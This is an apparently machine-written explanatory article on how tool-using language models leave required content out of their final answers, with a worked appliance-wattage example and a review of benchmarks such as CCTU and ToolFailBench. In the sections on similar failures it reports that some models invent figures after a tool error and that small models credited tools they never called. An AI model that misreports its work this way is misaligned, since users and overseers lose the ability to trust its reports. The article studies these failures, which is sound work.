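# Required content that language models leave out when they summarise tool results

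## How a model turns tool results into an answer

A tool-using language model is a large language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that can call other software, such as a web search, a shop's order database or a service that looks up product specifications, while it works on a request. The model gathers what the tools return and then writes an answer for the person who asked. It usually condenses pages of search results or long database records into a few sentences. Sometimes the answer leaves out something that the request explicitly required, although the model had everything it needed to include it. This error appears in the last step, but the earlier steps determine what the model could have written.

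### The tool-use loop

Programmers make a tool available to a model by describing the tool's name, purpose and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model outputs a structured request, other software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the conversation.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The model has access to a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. The model responds with a *tool call*, a message that names get_weather and gives Paris as the location. The application (the program that connects the user, the model and the tools) runs the weather code and obtains a *tool output*, the text or data that a tool returns to the model after a call. Here the output is a record with temperature 25 and unit C. The application passes the record to the model,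 which writes a sentence telling the user that it is 25C in Paris.

Longer tasks repeat this cycle:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model responds with one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs the tools and collects their outputs.
4. The application sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's tool calls and the tool outputs.
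5. The cycle returns to step 2 until the model responds without calling a tool.

The *final answer* is the message without tool calls in which the model reports back to the user. Anthropic notes that the loop can also end for other reasons, such as a refusal or an output length limit, so the last message may be incomplete.

Two pieces of text define the task before any tool runs. The *system prompt* contains standing instructions from whoever built the application, such as the model's role, the rules it must follow and the form its answers should take. The *user request* is the question or order that a person types. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for tool use, gives a complete task that shows both. Its system prompt requires the model to rely only on tool outputs, to stop after at most 20 rounds and to end the final answer with a period. The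 user request asks which is older, the telephone or a monument that the model must identify from a chain of clues. The first tool call identifies Plato. Later calls lead through Athens, democracy, Benjamin Franklin and Pennsylvania to the Liberty Bell, and only then can the model look up the dates of the bell (1752) and the telephone (1876). The correct answer is a single letter, "a", for the monument.

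In a simpler task from the same benchmark, the model has to find the total wattage of two kitchen appliances, the GE Profile PHP900 induction cooktop and the Bosch 800 Series induction range. It has to call a product-specification tool once for each appliance, and it can make both calls at once because neither depends on the other. The tool returns 9,700 W for the cooktop and 5,000 W for the range. The model then has to add these figures to get the total, 14,700 W.

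### What the model has in view and what the user sees

The model writes its final answer from one long text, its *context*, which has grown with every turn of the loop. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, express this step in a compact notation. With the subscripts left out, it reads:

y = M(q, s, c, z)

M is the model, q the user request, s the system prompt, c the tool call, z the tool output and y the final answer. Each further call adds another c and z to the input. For the wattage question, the input is q, s, two calls and two outputs, one with 9,700 W and one with 5,000 W. The application resends the earlier messages with each new request, so the input still includes the system prompt's rules and every tool output when the model writes y.

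*OpenAI Harmony Response Format* (OpenAI, 2025) documents how such a context is laid out for the gpt-oss models. Every message is labelled with a role: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. If instructions conflict, roles earlier in this list take priority over later ones, so tool outputs rank last. The developer message contains the instructions that most people would call the system prompt. The context also includes the model's reasoning between tool calls, because OpenAI tells developers to pass that reasoning back to the model while the calls continue.

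A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so for very long tasks some applications use *context compaction*, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. After compaction, the model may have only as much of an early instruction or tool output as the summary repeats. The wattage task is far too short to need compaction.

The user sees much less of the session than the model does. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, meaning models that work through many tool calls on their own, and separates what the user has seen from what only the agent has seen. The user has seen their own messages, the files they supplied and the agent's earlier replies. Only the agent has seen the tool calls and outputs, its notes and working documents, and any summaries from compaction.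 Often, the user reads only the final answer.

In OpenAI's Harmony format, the model can also write a preamble, a short message to the user about the steps it is about to take. The preamble comes before the tool calls it describes, so it cannot include their results.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in customer service, where the model has the shop's policies as well as its records. In one case, a customer wants to cancel one item, a garden hose, but the shop's system can cancel only the whole order. Only the model has that rule in its context, so the customer decides without knowing it unless the model mentions it. The wattage question has a milder version of this problem, because a user who receives only the total cannot work out how much either appliance draws or check the addition.

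### Constraints on an answer

A *constraint* is a condition that a response must satisfy. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) uses the word for conditions on both the structure and the content of a response. In CCTU, Ye and colleagues sort the constraints on the final answer into three kinds:

- A length constraint sets a minimum or maximum size, for example at most 30 words.
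- A format constraint fixes the presentation, for example plain text, a table or JSON, a notation of named fields that other programs can read.
- A content constraint names something that must appear in the answer, such as a keyword, an identifier or a particular language.

Other constraints in the benchmark limit how the model does the task, rather than what its answer contains. The wattage task, for instance, limits the number of tool calls. A language model drafted that limit as one call, and human reviewers raised it to two because the question needs two lookups.

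An answer can satisfy constraints on length and format but break one on content, so checking its format doesn't show whether the required content is present. For example, a JSON object with a single field, "total", and the value "14,700 W" is short and correctly formed, but it would fail a content constraint that asks for a reference code.

Researchers define content constraints differently. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier framework from partly the same team, treats language as a separate category and defines content constraints through keywords, identifiers and punctuation. By that definition, the rule that the Liberty Bell answer must end with a period is a content constraint, even though the period adds no information. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) instead groups keywords with word counts as "hard" constraints,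 which concern wording and size, and uses "soft" for constraints on meaning and organisation, such as the style of the text or the method of reasoning. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "content" alone whether an answer needs a particular string of characters or a particular fact.

An *instruction-following evaluation* measures how reliably a model satisfies the constraints in a request. One test request in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) asks for a short essay about renewable energy under four constraints. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight characters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Each constraint has its own *validator*, a small program that checks whether the response meets it. The response passes only if all four validators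 accept it, so an essay that meets the other three constraints but omits "wind" fails, even though the validators also record degrees of compliance.

That evaluation involves no tools, and the request lists every word that must appear. A request to a tool-using model can also require content that the request doesn't contain, such as a figure the model can get only by looking it up.

### Literal and informational elements

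Suppose that the system prompt for the wattage question contains an additional rule. The rule is an invention for illustration and does not come from CCTU: the final answer must give the wattage of each appliance, the total, and the reference code REF-204. It creates four *required elements*, things that the request or its standing instructions explicitly say the final answer must contain. The model makes both lookups, receives both figures and writes this final answer:

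> The two appliances draw 14,700 W together.

The addition is correct, and a user who didn't know the rule would probably be satisfied because the sentence answers their question. But the sentence contains only one of the four required elements.

| Required element | Kind | Source | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 W for the cooktop | Informational | First tool output | No |
| 5,000 W for the range | Informational | Second tool output | No |
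| 14,700 W in total | Informational | Sum of the two tool outputs | Yes |
| REF-204 | Literal | System prompt | No |

The model could have written a complete answer in one sentence, without another tool call: "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W and the Bosch range 5,000 W, 14,700 W in total (REF-204)."

The code REF-204 is a *literal element*, a required element that is known before the model calls any tool. Keywords and set phrases, such as a fixed disclaimer, are also literal elements. The three wattages are *informational elements*, whose content must come from the tools. The total is also informational, even though no tool returned it, because the model needs both outputs to calculate it.

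An element's appearance doesn't show whether it is literal or informational. If the rule asked for "the reference code that the lookup returns", the code would be informational because nobody could write it down beforehand. But if a user typed that the cooktop draws 9,700 W and told the model to repeat the figure, 9,700 W would be literal.

The difference affects how someone can check the answer. A programmer can write a validator for REF-204 before the model runs, because it only has to search the final answer for that string. A validator for the cooktop's wattage needs the correct figure first, and it should also accept an answer that gives it as 9.7 kW.

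The two kinds of required content can also be missing for different reasons. REF-204 was in the model's instructions, so the model could have copied it whatever the tools did. A wattage might be missing because the model skipped a lookup, or because the tool returned nothing usable, which is the situation Sethi and colleagues study. In the wattage example, both tool outputs arrived intact, so the model had both figures in its context when it left them out.

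## What counts as dropping required content

The answer "The two appliances draw 14,700 W together" leaves out three things that the instructions asked for, even though the model had all three. The model might have written an equally incomplete answer if the product-specification tool had failed, and the user couldn't have told the two cases apart. A useful definition separates them because preventing the failure means repairing the tool in one case and changing how the model writes its answer in the other.

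### Three conditions

A *response-content error* occurs when three things are true:

1. The request or its standing instructions explicitly ask for a certain element.
2. The model was able to supply that element.
3. The final answer lacks it.

The same definition fits into a short formula. Let R be the set of required elements in the user request q and the system prompt s. For each element r in R, let A(r) = 1 if q, s and the tool outputs z contain r or everything needed to work it out, and A(r) = 0 otherwise. Let P(r) = 1 if the final answer states r, and P(r) = 0 if it doesn't. The set of dropped elements is then:

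D = {r in R : A(r) = 1 and P(r) = 0}

The answer has a response-content error if D contains at least one element.

In the wattage example, R has four members, and A(r) = 1 for each. The answer includes only the total, so D contains the two separate wattages and the code.

*Coverage*, the share of required elements that an answer contains, is 1 in 4 here, or 25%. Low coverage doesn't always mean the model dropped something. Suppose the range lookup had returned an error and the model had reported the cooktop's wattage, the code and the error. Coverage would be 50%, because the answer would lack the range's wattage and the total. D would be empty, because the model had no way to supply either figure.

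In the second condition, the formula limits "able to supply" to material that reached the model during the session and anything the model can derive from it, such as the sum of two wattages. This excludes figures that the model could have fetched with one more tool call but didn't. If those counted, nearly every unfinished task would contain a response-content error.

Required content still counts as dropped if it reached the model and was later lost in context compaction. If a compaction summary omits REF-204 and the final answer therefore lacks it, the answer has a response-content error. The definition applies regardless of cause, so an answer has the same error if an output length limit cuts it off just before REF-204.

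### Failures that look similar

This table gives invented examples of other ways the wattage task can go wrong. Each answer includes REF-204 so that the code doesn't complicate the comparison.

| Failure | What the model did | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool never called | Answered without a lookup | "I don't have the wattage of either appliance (REF-204)." |
| Early stop | Looked up the cooktop, then answered | "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W (REF-204)." |
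| Misread output | Made both lookups, but read 5,000 W as 500 W | "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W and the Bosch range 500 W, 10,200 W in total (REF-204)." |
| Ignored output | Made both lookups, but gave a cooktop wattage it remembered from training | "The GE cooktop draws 7,200 W and the Bosch range 5,000 W, 12,200 W in total (REF-204)." |
| Invented value | Received an error for the range and made up a figure | "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W and the Bosch range 5,400 W, 15,100 W in total (REF-204)." |
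| Wrong format | Had to write a JSON object, but wrote a sentence | "The GE cooktop draws 9,700 W and the Bosch range 5,000 W, 14,700 W in total (REF-204)." |

When the model skips the lookups or stops early, it never receives the missing wattages, so it can't have dropped them. The final answer alone may not reveal this. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models use what their tools return, describes two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, that completed no valid tool call on the tasks that needed one. Several of their answers still credited a tool and gave plausible figures, and only the session record shows that no lookup took place.

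Misread outputs, remembered figures and inventions are harder to classify, because the answer still gives a wattage for each appliance. These are errors of accuracy rather than dropped content. An answer that gives 500 W for the range arguably lacks the required 5,000 W, but the rule requires the range's wattage and the answer gives one, so the user gets false information rather than a gap. For an informational element, P(r) is therefore 1 whenever the answer gives a value for it, right or wrong. A literal element is present only if the answer contains the exact string, so an answer with REF-240 instead of REF-204 lacks the required element.

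An answer that is wrong only in its format drops no required content, even if a program that expects JSON can't read it. Counting format errors as failures can lower a model's score a great deal. *TOOLCOMP* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 485 questions that require several tool calls, graded models in two ways. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answer, accepted correct answers in a poor format, but a program that compared each answer with the reference rejected them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 61.83% with the judge and 38.92% with the program, and Cohere's Command R+ fell from 26.13% to zero. The researchers inspected the answers that only the judge had accepted and traced every discrepancy to formatting.

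An answer can also have more than one failure. If the model skips the range lookup and leaves out the code, the range's wattage is missing because of the skipped call, so D contains only REF-204.

### Where error taxonomies place missing content

Early evaluations of tool use mostly tested whether models called the right tool with the right arguments. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) objected in *FunctionChat-Bench* that researchers had left out or only partly covered the messages that users read. Their benchmark, from the South Korean company Kakao, includes 45 Korean dialogues in which the model writes a total of 200 turns. In 71 of those turns, the model has to tell the user what a tool returned, which the researchers call answer completion. GPT-4 marked each turn as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers reversed 5.5% of its decisions. The eight models passed between 77% and 99% of the answer-completion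 turns.

The failures that Lee and colleagues describe in these turns are mainly irrelevant or false replies. In one dialogue, after a tool saved a user's shopping list, the model asked for the title and content of a calendar appointment. Solar, the model with the lowest pass rate, showed this tendency. Google's Gemini models sometimes replaced a tool's result with their own outdated knowledge.

The grading was also lenient about omissions, because GPT-4 was instructed to accept replies slightly more concise than the reference. In another dialogue, a user asks about the weather in Pangyo, and the tool returns a temperature of 2 degrees and the description "cloudy". The user doesn't specify which of these the reply must include, so a grader could reasonably pass a reply that gives only the temperature. The pass rates therefore show whether replies agree with the tool outputs, but little about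 whether they are complete.

ToolComp has a separate category for missing content. Nath and colleagues tested 16 models, which answered 46.64% of the questions correctly on average. They used GPT-4 Turbo to sort the failures into nine categories. "Final Answer Missing Information" applies when the model reaches a final answer, but that answer "fails to answer all parts of the prompt". Other categories cover stopping early, misunderstanding tool outputs and inventing information.

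One of the sample questions behind the benchmark asks for the correlation between meat consumption and heart attack rates across countries, and for the slope of the fitted line. The model has to find the data and run a regression, which produces both numbers. If the model then reports only the correlation, the omission meets all three conditions, because the question names the slope, the model has calculated it, and the answer lacks it. ToolComp's category closely matches the definition, although it refers only to the prompt, not to standing instructions such as the rule that requires REF-204.

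The evidence on how often information is missing is weaker. The categories can overlap, so one failed answer may count under several of them. GPT-4 Turbo assigned all the labels. Nath and colleagues inspected individual cases and describe the labels as reasonably accurate, but don't report how often people agreed with the labels. They also give no exact share for missing information, only a chart of the counts for each model on the 287 questions designed to resemble business use.

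Other taxonomies have no category for the error. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of tool calls, sorts failed sessions under nine labels, including planning, tool selection, reasoning, "observation use" and "incomplete execution". None covers content missing from the answer. Someone applying these labels to the dropped slope would have to choose between "observation use", which would group it with other mistakes in handling tool outputs, and "incomplete execution", even though the model executed every step.

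### Categories that mix several failures

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most exact counts of final-step failures in *Beyond Function Calling*. They tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools. A tool might time out, rename a field or contradict another tool, but every task still had at least one route to the correct answer. The models failed in 8,130 of 13,272 attempts, and the researchers assigned each failure to exactly one category.

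| Category | What the model did | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation | Kept calling tools but didn't recover | 3,952 | 48.6% |
| Early abandonment | Stopped early or gave an invalid answer | 2,172 | 26.7% |
| Answer synthesis failure | Used the tools but gave the wrong final answer | 1,091 | 13.4% |
| Under-utilization | Used too few of the tools | 915 | 11.3% |

The 13.4% is not the rate at which models drop content from their answers. Every task asks for a single value, such as the calories in a meal (619 kcal) or a discount code that several shops accept (SAVE10), so an answer can't include some required elements and omit others. A model can fall into this category by adding up the calories incorrectly or by trusting a faulty tool output.

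The sorting method adds to the problem because it doesn't measure what an answer left out. Tian and colleagues used a rule with four signals: whether the final answer was valid, whether the model kept using tools after the first error, how many calls it made after that error, and how its total calls compared with the number of tools in the task. The share of failures classed as synthesis failures also varies widely by model, from 6.3% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite to 24.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The counts support a narrower conclusion, that when tools are unreliable, models fail far more often while gathering information than while turning it into an answer.

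Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, combine omissions with unfinished work. They ran four open Qwen models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, through simulated customer-service conversations and used GPT-4o to identify why each failed conversation went wrong. One of their four categories is "Incomplete Fulfillment or Early Stopping". It applies when the model does any of the following:

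- It addresses only some parts of a request.
- It gives up after a difficulty without trying an alternative.
- It receives the user's go-ahead for an action but never carries it out.
- It ends the conversation with tasks unfinished.

Of the failure categories, only partly addressed requests can involve dropped content, and the missing part may be an action, such as a refund, rather than information. Partly addressing the request was the main cause of failure in the telehealth and telecoms conversations, though those sets are small, with 20 and 18 tasks. In the retail and airline conversations, the leading causes were broken company rules and misinterpreted requests. Saeidi and colleagues show the shares only in charts, and a share for the whole category would count replies that omit a price together with refunds that were never made.

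ToolFailBench isolates the last step more carefully. Of its 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 require a tool. In these, the tool returns a value chosen to differ from the one a model probably learned in training, such as an unexpected share price. If the model makes a valid tool call, it receives the result and must then answer without further calls. Soni can therefore distinguish a skipped tool call from a result that the model received but didn't use, which the benchmark labels "Result-Ignore".

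Across 19 models, the result-ignoring rate ranged from 0.67% to 30.43% of the tasks that required a tool. The two Llama 3.1 models had by far the highest rates, and the other 17 stayed below 5.5%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped tools more often than it ignored results, with skipping rates between 11.80% and 28.53%. When a simple rule assigned the labels, the median result-ignoring rate for the 17 lower-rate models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and market values may compete with what the tool returns, but warns against concluding that finance is inherently harder.

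Result-ignoring still mixes two failures. The rule searches the final answer for the value the tool returned and flags any answer that lacks it. An answer that omits a share price, which is a response-content error, therefore gets the same label as one that gives a remembered price, which is an accuracy error. Soni doesn't report how many flagged answers are of each kind, so the rates are at best an upper limit on how often models gave no value at all.

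ToolFailBench and the benchmark by Tian and colleagues would also miss the original wattage error. If the expected value were 14,700 W, both would mark the total alone as correct, because neither checks whether the answer contains a second or third required element.

### Hard cases

A clear paraphrase is enough if the instructions ask for a fact, but not if they require a disclaimer in set wording. Soni found that the rule in ToolFailBench could reject faithful paraphrases, so he added two model judges and took the majority label of the three. The average share of tasks on which models were judged to have used their tools correctly rose from 71.05% under the rule alone to 75.02%, although some of the changed labels may not have involved paraphrases. For ignored results, raw agreement among the three raters was 86%. Agreement corrected for chance was only 0.53, where 0 is the level expected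 by chance and 1 is perfect, but Soni attributes such low values mainly to the rarity of the label.

A rounded figure such as "almost 15 kW" states a total, but less precisely than the tool outputs allow, so it is an error of accuracy rather than an omission. In their exact-match grading, Nath and colleagues accepted numbers within a set tolerance because online sources differ.

Suppose instead that the answer gives 9,700 W, 5,000 W and the code, but no total. This is a response-content error because the rule explicitly requires the total, even though most readers could add the two figures. If derivable values counted as present, the result would depend on the reader's skill, and an answer could supply a table of meat consumption and heart attack rates and leave the reader to calculate the slope. The missing total does little harm, and a grader might reasonably give the error less weight.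 However, an answer doesn't need a separate phrase for every element. If both appliances drew 5,000 W, "Each draws 5,000 W" would state both wattages.

If the range lookup returns nothing and the model reports that it couldn't find the figure, the second condition isn't met and the model has made no response-content error. If the model leaves out the range without mentioning the failed lookup, it fails to disclose a gap that the user ought to know about. That omission is a response-content error only if the instructions explicitly tell the model to report missing data. The same reasoning applies to a model that gives up after a timeout in one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, because the value never reached the model, even though another call might have produced it.

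An empty result can also be required content. Suppose the rule for the wattage task also asked for any safety recalls, and the recall database worked properly and returned an empty list. The tool has then supplied the required content, which is that no recalls are on record. If the answer doesn't mention recalls, it drops that content, and the user can't tell whether the model checked.

Length limits complicate the second condition, because a model may be able to supply each element separately but have no room for all of them. Suppose the wattage answer may have at most 16 characters. The shortest readable version with all four elements, "9700 5000 14700 REF-204", takes 23. No model could satisfy this request, so the fault lies with whoever wrote it. A model can still drop more than the limit requires. "14,700 W REF-204" uses exactly 16 characters and has no room for another wattage. "14,700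 W" uses only eight, which leaves room for a space and the code, so that answer contains a response-content error. A workable test is whether the model could have added a missing element to its answer without breaking the limit. This test also covers wordy answers. Under a limit of 20 words, the complete sentence about the two appliances fits with three words to spare, so leaving out the code to make room for an introduction is also an error.

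The model might also have told the user the cooktop's wattage earlier in the session and then left it out of the final answer. If the instructions say that the final answer must contain the figure, the earlier message doesn't satisfy them. This rule is strict because an application may store or forward only the last message. If the user only asked to be told the figure at some point, the earlier message is enough. A tool output is never enough, since the user may not see it.

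The definition excludes requirements that a request only implies. In the case from Li and colleagues, the customer with the garden hose would want to know the shop's rule on cancellations but never asks for it. An assistant that withholds the rule has served the customer badly. Yet if every useful fact were required, R would have no clear limit, and two graders could list different elements for the same request. Saeidi and colleagues group overlooked implied wishes with misinterpretation and invention in a separate category. The narrow definition makes the error easier to count but leaves out some harmful omissions. It also leaves out replies that contain every required element in terms the user can't interpret.

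## The CCTU benchmark's finding on response content

Ye and colleagues claim that models lose required content largely because they summarise what the tools returned. The claim takes up one sentence of their analysis of CCTU, the benchmark that contains the wattage and Liberty Bell tasks, which they released in March 2026. They tested nine models on 200 tasks, and no model completed more than 20% of them without breaking a constraint. How well the results support the claim depends on what the tests measured and on what the models' instructions contained.

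### The tasks and their source

All 200 tasks come from FTRL, a dataset for training and testing models in tool use that Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*. They wrote the questions by hand and built the tools with help from GPT-4o. Each question breaks down into one or more sub-questions, and each sub-question has a tool. The tools are small Python programs that store the correct answers, so they give the same result every time and don't depend on a website or outside service. The researchers also added tools that a question doesn't need, to make choosing the right one harder.

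The test set has 50 questions in each of four groups, which differ in how the sub-questions depend on each other.

| Group | Sub-questions | Average number of sub-questions | Average number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Only one | 1.00 | 7.96 |
| Parallel single-hop | Independent of each other | 2.02 | 7.48 |
| Multi-hop | Each needs the previous answer | 5.72 | 10.34 |
| Parallel multi-hop | Some independent, some not | 7.66 | 11.26 |

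The wattage task belongs to the parallel single-hop group and the Liberty Bell task to the parallel multi-hop group.

These questions are difficult even without constraints. In Ye and colleagues' FTRL experiments, Claude 4.0 Sonnet solved 56.07% of the sub-questions on average, the best result for any model they hadn't trained on the dataset. It solved only 36% in the single-hop group.

A case from CCTU helps explain why a strong model can fail at a single lookup. The user asks what type of vehicle the European Parliament voted to ban from sale starting in 2035. The tool returns the answer only if the model fills in five parameters correctly, including the vehicle type, "combustion engine", so the model practically has to guess the answer before it can look it up.

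### How the constraints got into a task

CCTU adds constraints to these questions. Its 12 types fall into four dimensions:

- **Resource:** limits on the number of rounds, on the total number of tool calls, and on calls to a particular tool.
- **Behaviour:** rules about which tool must come before another, which tools the model must call together, and how many it may call at once.
- **Toolset:** use only tools and parameters that exist, supply every mandatory parameter, and give each value in the right data type.
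- **Response:** the length, format and content of the final answer.

The toolset constraints were already part of FTRL's tool descriptions. Ye and colleagues added the others with the help of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in four steps:

1. Qwen3-32B solved each task, with access to the tools' program code and a list of the sub-questions it hadn't solved yet. The solution kept its failed attempts.
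2. A program went through the nine remaining constraint types and selected each with a probability of 50%, skipping any that didn't suit the task. A question with one sub-question, for example, can't have a rule about the order of calls. Qwen3-32B then wrote a specific constraint of each selected type that the known solution could satisfy.
3. Qwen3-32B checked the constraints for contradictions, such as a limit of one round on a task that needs several, and revised them until the check passed.
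4. Qwen3-32B wrote a short background for the task and turned a general template into a system prompt containing the constraints.

Six graduate students in computer science then reviewed the tasks and the validators, which Qwen3-32B had also helped to write. Each task had to satisfy two reviewers in a row. The reviewers revised 44 of the 200 tasks, including the wattage task, whose limit of one call was impossible to meet.

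Each finished task has 4 to 12 constraint types, about seven on average. The prompts, including the tool descriptions, average 4,754 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). With a selection probability of 50%, about 100 of the 200 tasks would have a content constraint, though Ye and colleagues show the actual number only in a chart.

Requirements on the final answer vary widely. The answer to the Liberty Bell task only has to end with a period. Another task requires a JSON object with a "countries" field for two country names and a "date" field in a format such as "March 2023". The field names are literal elements, and the countries and the date are informational ones.

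### Solve rate and perfect solve rate

While a model works, a checking program inspects each of its outputs. If an output breaks a constraint, the program sends the model an error message and prompts it to correct the output. A constraint is *satisfied* if the model never broke it, *soft-satisfied* if the model broke it and then corrected the mistake, and *unsatisfied* otherwise.

Ye and colleagues calculate two scores from these states, the solve rate (SR) and the perfect solve rate (PSR):

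SR = (1/N) Σ I[every q(i,j) is solved, and every c(i,k) is satisfied or soft-satisfied]

PSR = (1/N) Σ I[every q(i,j) is solved, and every c(i,k) is satisfied]

N is the number of tasks, q(i,j) is sub-question j of task i, and c(i,k) is constraint k of that task. I[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums the results over all tasks.

Suppose the wattage task required the code REF-204. A model looks up both figures but leaves the code out of its answer, then adds the code after receiving an error message. The task counts towards SR but not towards PSR.

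Each model ran three times with thinking (reasoning that the model writes before it acts or answers) and three times without. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | SR, thinking | PSR, thinking | SR, no thinking | PSR, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.50 | 18.17 | 20.33 | 16.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.83 | 16.50 | 18.17 | 14.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.17 | 14.83 | 34.50 | 15.50 |
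| Seed-2.0-Pro | 20.33 | 14.83 | 18.17 | 10.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24.83 | 10.67 | 21.33 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.33 | 10.50 | 19.00 | 10.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.00 | 9.00 | 17.00 | 6.50 |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.83 | 8.17 | 11.50 | 8.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.33 | 7.67 | 22.67 | 10.67 |

Every task that counts towards PSR also counts towards SR, so the difference between the two scores is the share of tasks that a model completed only after correcting itself. For Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, the difference is 19.34 percentage points (34.17 minus 14.83), more than half of the tasks it completed. For GPT-5.2 it is 6.33 points, about a quarter of the tasks it completed. Ye and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 breaks more constraints than GPT-5.2 but also repairs more of them, while GPT-5.2 has trouble recovering. In an application with no checking program, nothing would prompt Claude to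 make those repairs, so PSR better reflects what a user would receive.

Neither formula tests whether the final answer is right. CCTU uses FTRL's scoring, which counts a sub-question as solved once the tool has returned the expected output. For the wattage task, the expected outputs are the two separate wattages, not the total. If a model made both lookups and then wrote "I have found both appliances", every sub-question would count as solved, and only a response constraint could make the model fail. An answer that omits what the user asked for can therefore pass CCTU.

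In FTRL's training method, a model that has solved every sub-question earns a reward of 1 if its final message contains the expected answer, and still earns 0.5 if it doesn't.

### Which constraints the models broke

All nine models broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in as many as 86.83%. These figures cover all 12 constraint types together, so they don't show how many final answers lacked required content. Violations were most common in the resource dimension, where models most often exceeded the limit on total tool calls, and in the response dimension, where they mainly broke content constraints.

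Ye and colleagues plot a violation rate for each model and constraint type, but they don't give figures for individual types in the text. They report that, within the response dimension, models violate content constraints more often than length or format constraints, but they don't say by how much. They have released the tasks and code, so other researchers can repeat the test and record each violation separately.

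The CCTU paper attributes the content errors largely to models that summarise tool outputs while "failing to preserve key elements explicitly required in the original query". It presents this cause as established, but only hypothesises that models make excess tool calls because training rewards them for eventually succeeding by trial and error.

### Whether summarising explains the content errors

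The explanation combines four claims: content is the most common problem in final answers, the faulty answers are summaries, the instructions explicitly required the missing content, and summarising caused the omissions.

Validators recorded the violations, so the claim that content errors are the most common kind doesn't rest on anyone's impression of the answers. But the category covers more than omissions. For example, an answer in English breaks a rule that requires French, even if it reports every fact the tools returned. The ranking therefore shows that models often break rules about content, but it doesn't show specifically that they leave things out.

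There is little evidence that the faulty answers are summaries. Ye and colleagues don't report how many answers they read or how they decided that one was a summary. Some tasks also leave hardly anything to summarise, such as the Liberty Bell task, where the expected tool outputs are only names and years. A model that writes "a" without a period has broken the rule about the ending, and a fuller report of the tool results wouldn't have fixed that. The explanation fits the task with the countries and the date better, since a model could easily reduce its results to two country names and leave out the date.

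The claim that the requirements were explicit is the best supported of the four. Qwen3-32B had to state every constraint in plain words, and the reviewers checked the result. However, the model couldn't always meet an explicit requirement. Even the best model completed only about a third of the tasks, so many runs must have ended with failed lookups or uncorrected violations. If a lookup fails, the model has no date to include, but a validator that looks for one would still record a violation. The Liberty Bell prompt makes such answers likely, because it instructs the model to give its best answer with whatever it has when the rounds run out. Ye and colleagues don't separate these answers, which contain no response-content error, from answers that dropped available content.

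The claim about cause has the least support, and it can't directly explain missing literal elements. No tool returns REF-204, so a model could copy every tool output word for word and still leave it out. Summarising might still contribute indirectly, for example if the model focuses on the tool results and misses its other instructions, but that is a different explanation. The original explanation fits informational elements best, because they come from the tool outputs and can be dropped when the model condenses them. Without a breakdown of the content violations into literal and informational elements, nobody can tell how many the explanation could cover.

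A controlled test would keep the question, the requirements and the tool outputs the same and change only the final instruction, telling one group of models to summarise the results and another to report each returned value. If the second group left out far fewer required elements, that would be good evidence that summarising causes the loss. Ye and colleagues report neither such a comparison nor a count of causes. Their three case studies of model behaviour all concern tool calls, and none shows a final answer with something missing.

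### Where the models found the requirements

The tested models received most of their constraints in the system prompt, although the phrase "original query" suggests that they forgot something users had asked for. Early in the benchmark's construction, Qwen3-32B rewrote each question to include the constraints. In the last step, it was instructed to take the question out and move the constraints into the system prompt, putting each one in only one section.

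The Liberty Bell task, which Ye and colleagues print almost in full, shows the result. The user's message contains the question and general advice to use the tools and retry after errors. The rule about the period is in the system prompt's section on the final answer. That section comes after the model's role as a "Historical Temporal Analysis Agent", the ban on using its own knowledge, the limit of 20 rounds, what to do after an error, and two rules about particular tools.

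The omissions in CCTU are mostly failures to follow a standing instruction that the model saw once, near the start of a context that grew with every tool call. They still count as response-content errors, but the result may not apply when a user types "include the date" at the end of a short question. Ye and colleagues didn't vary the position of the requirements, so CCTU can't show whether models would do better in that situation.

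The same section of the prompt creates a second difficulty by telling the model, just before the rule about the period, to answer directly, "avoiding unnecessary preamble or summary". This pushes the model towards the shortest possible answer, which has little room for anything beyond the result. The instruction doesn't actually conflict with any content constraint, because required elements aren't unnecessary. The section also requires the model to derive its answer only from the tool outputs, and a model could take that as a reason to leave out a keyword or code that no tool returned.

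It isn't clear how many of the 200 prompts contain similar wording. Many plausibly do, because all of them grew out of one general template. But Qwen3-32B had instructions to delete any general sentence that conflicted with a specific constraint, and it may have removed some of the advice to be brief. If the advice is common, then some of the content errors come from models following it, and the result is less informative about what models do when they haven't been asked to be brief.

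### With and without thinking

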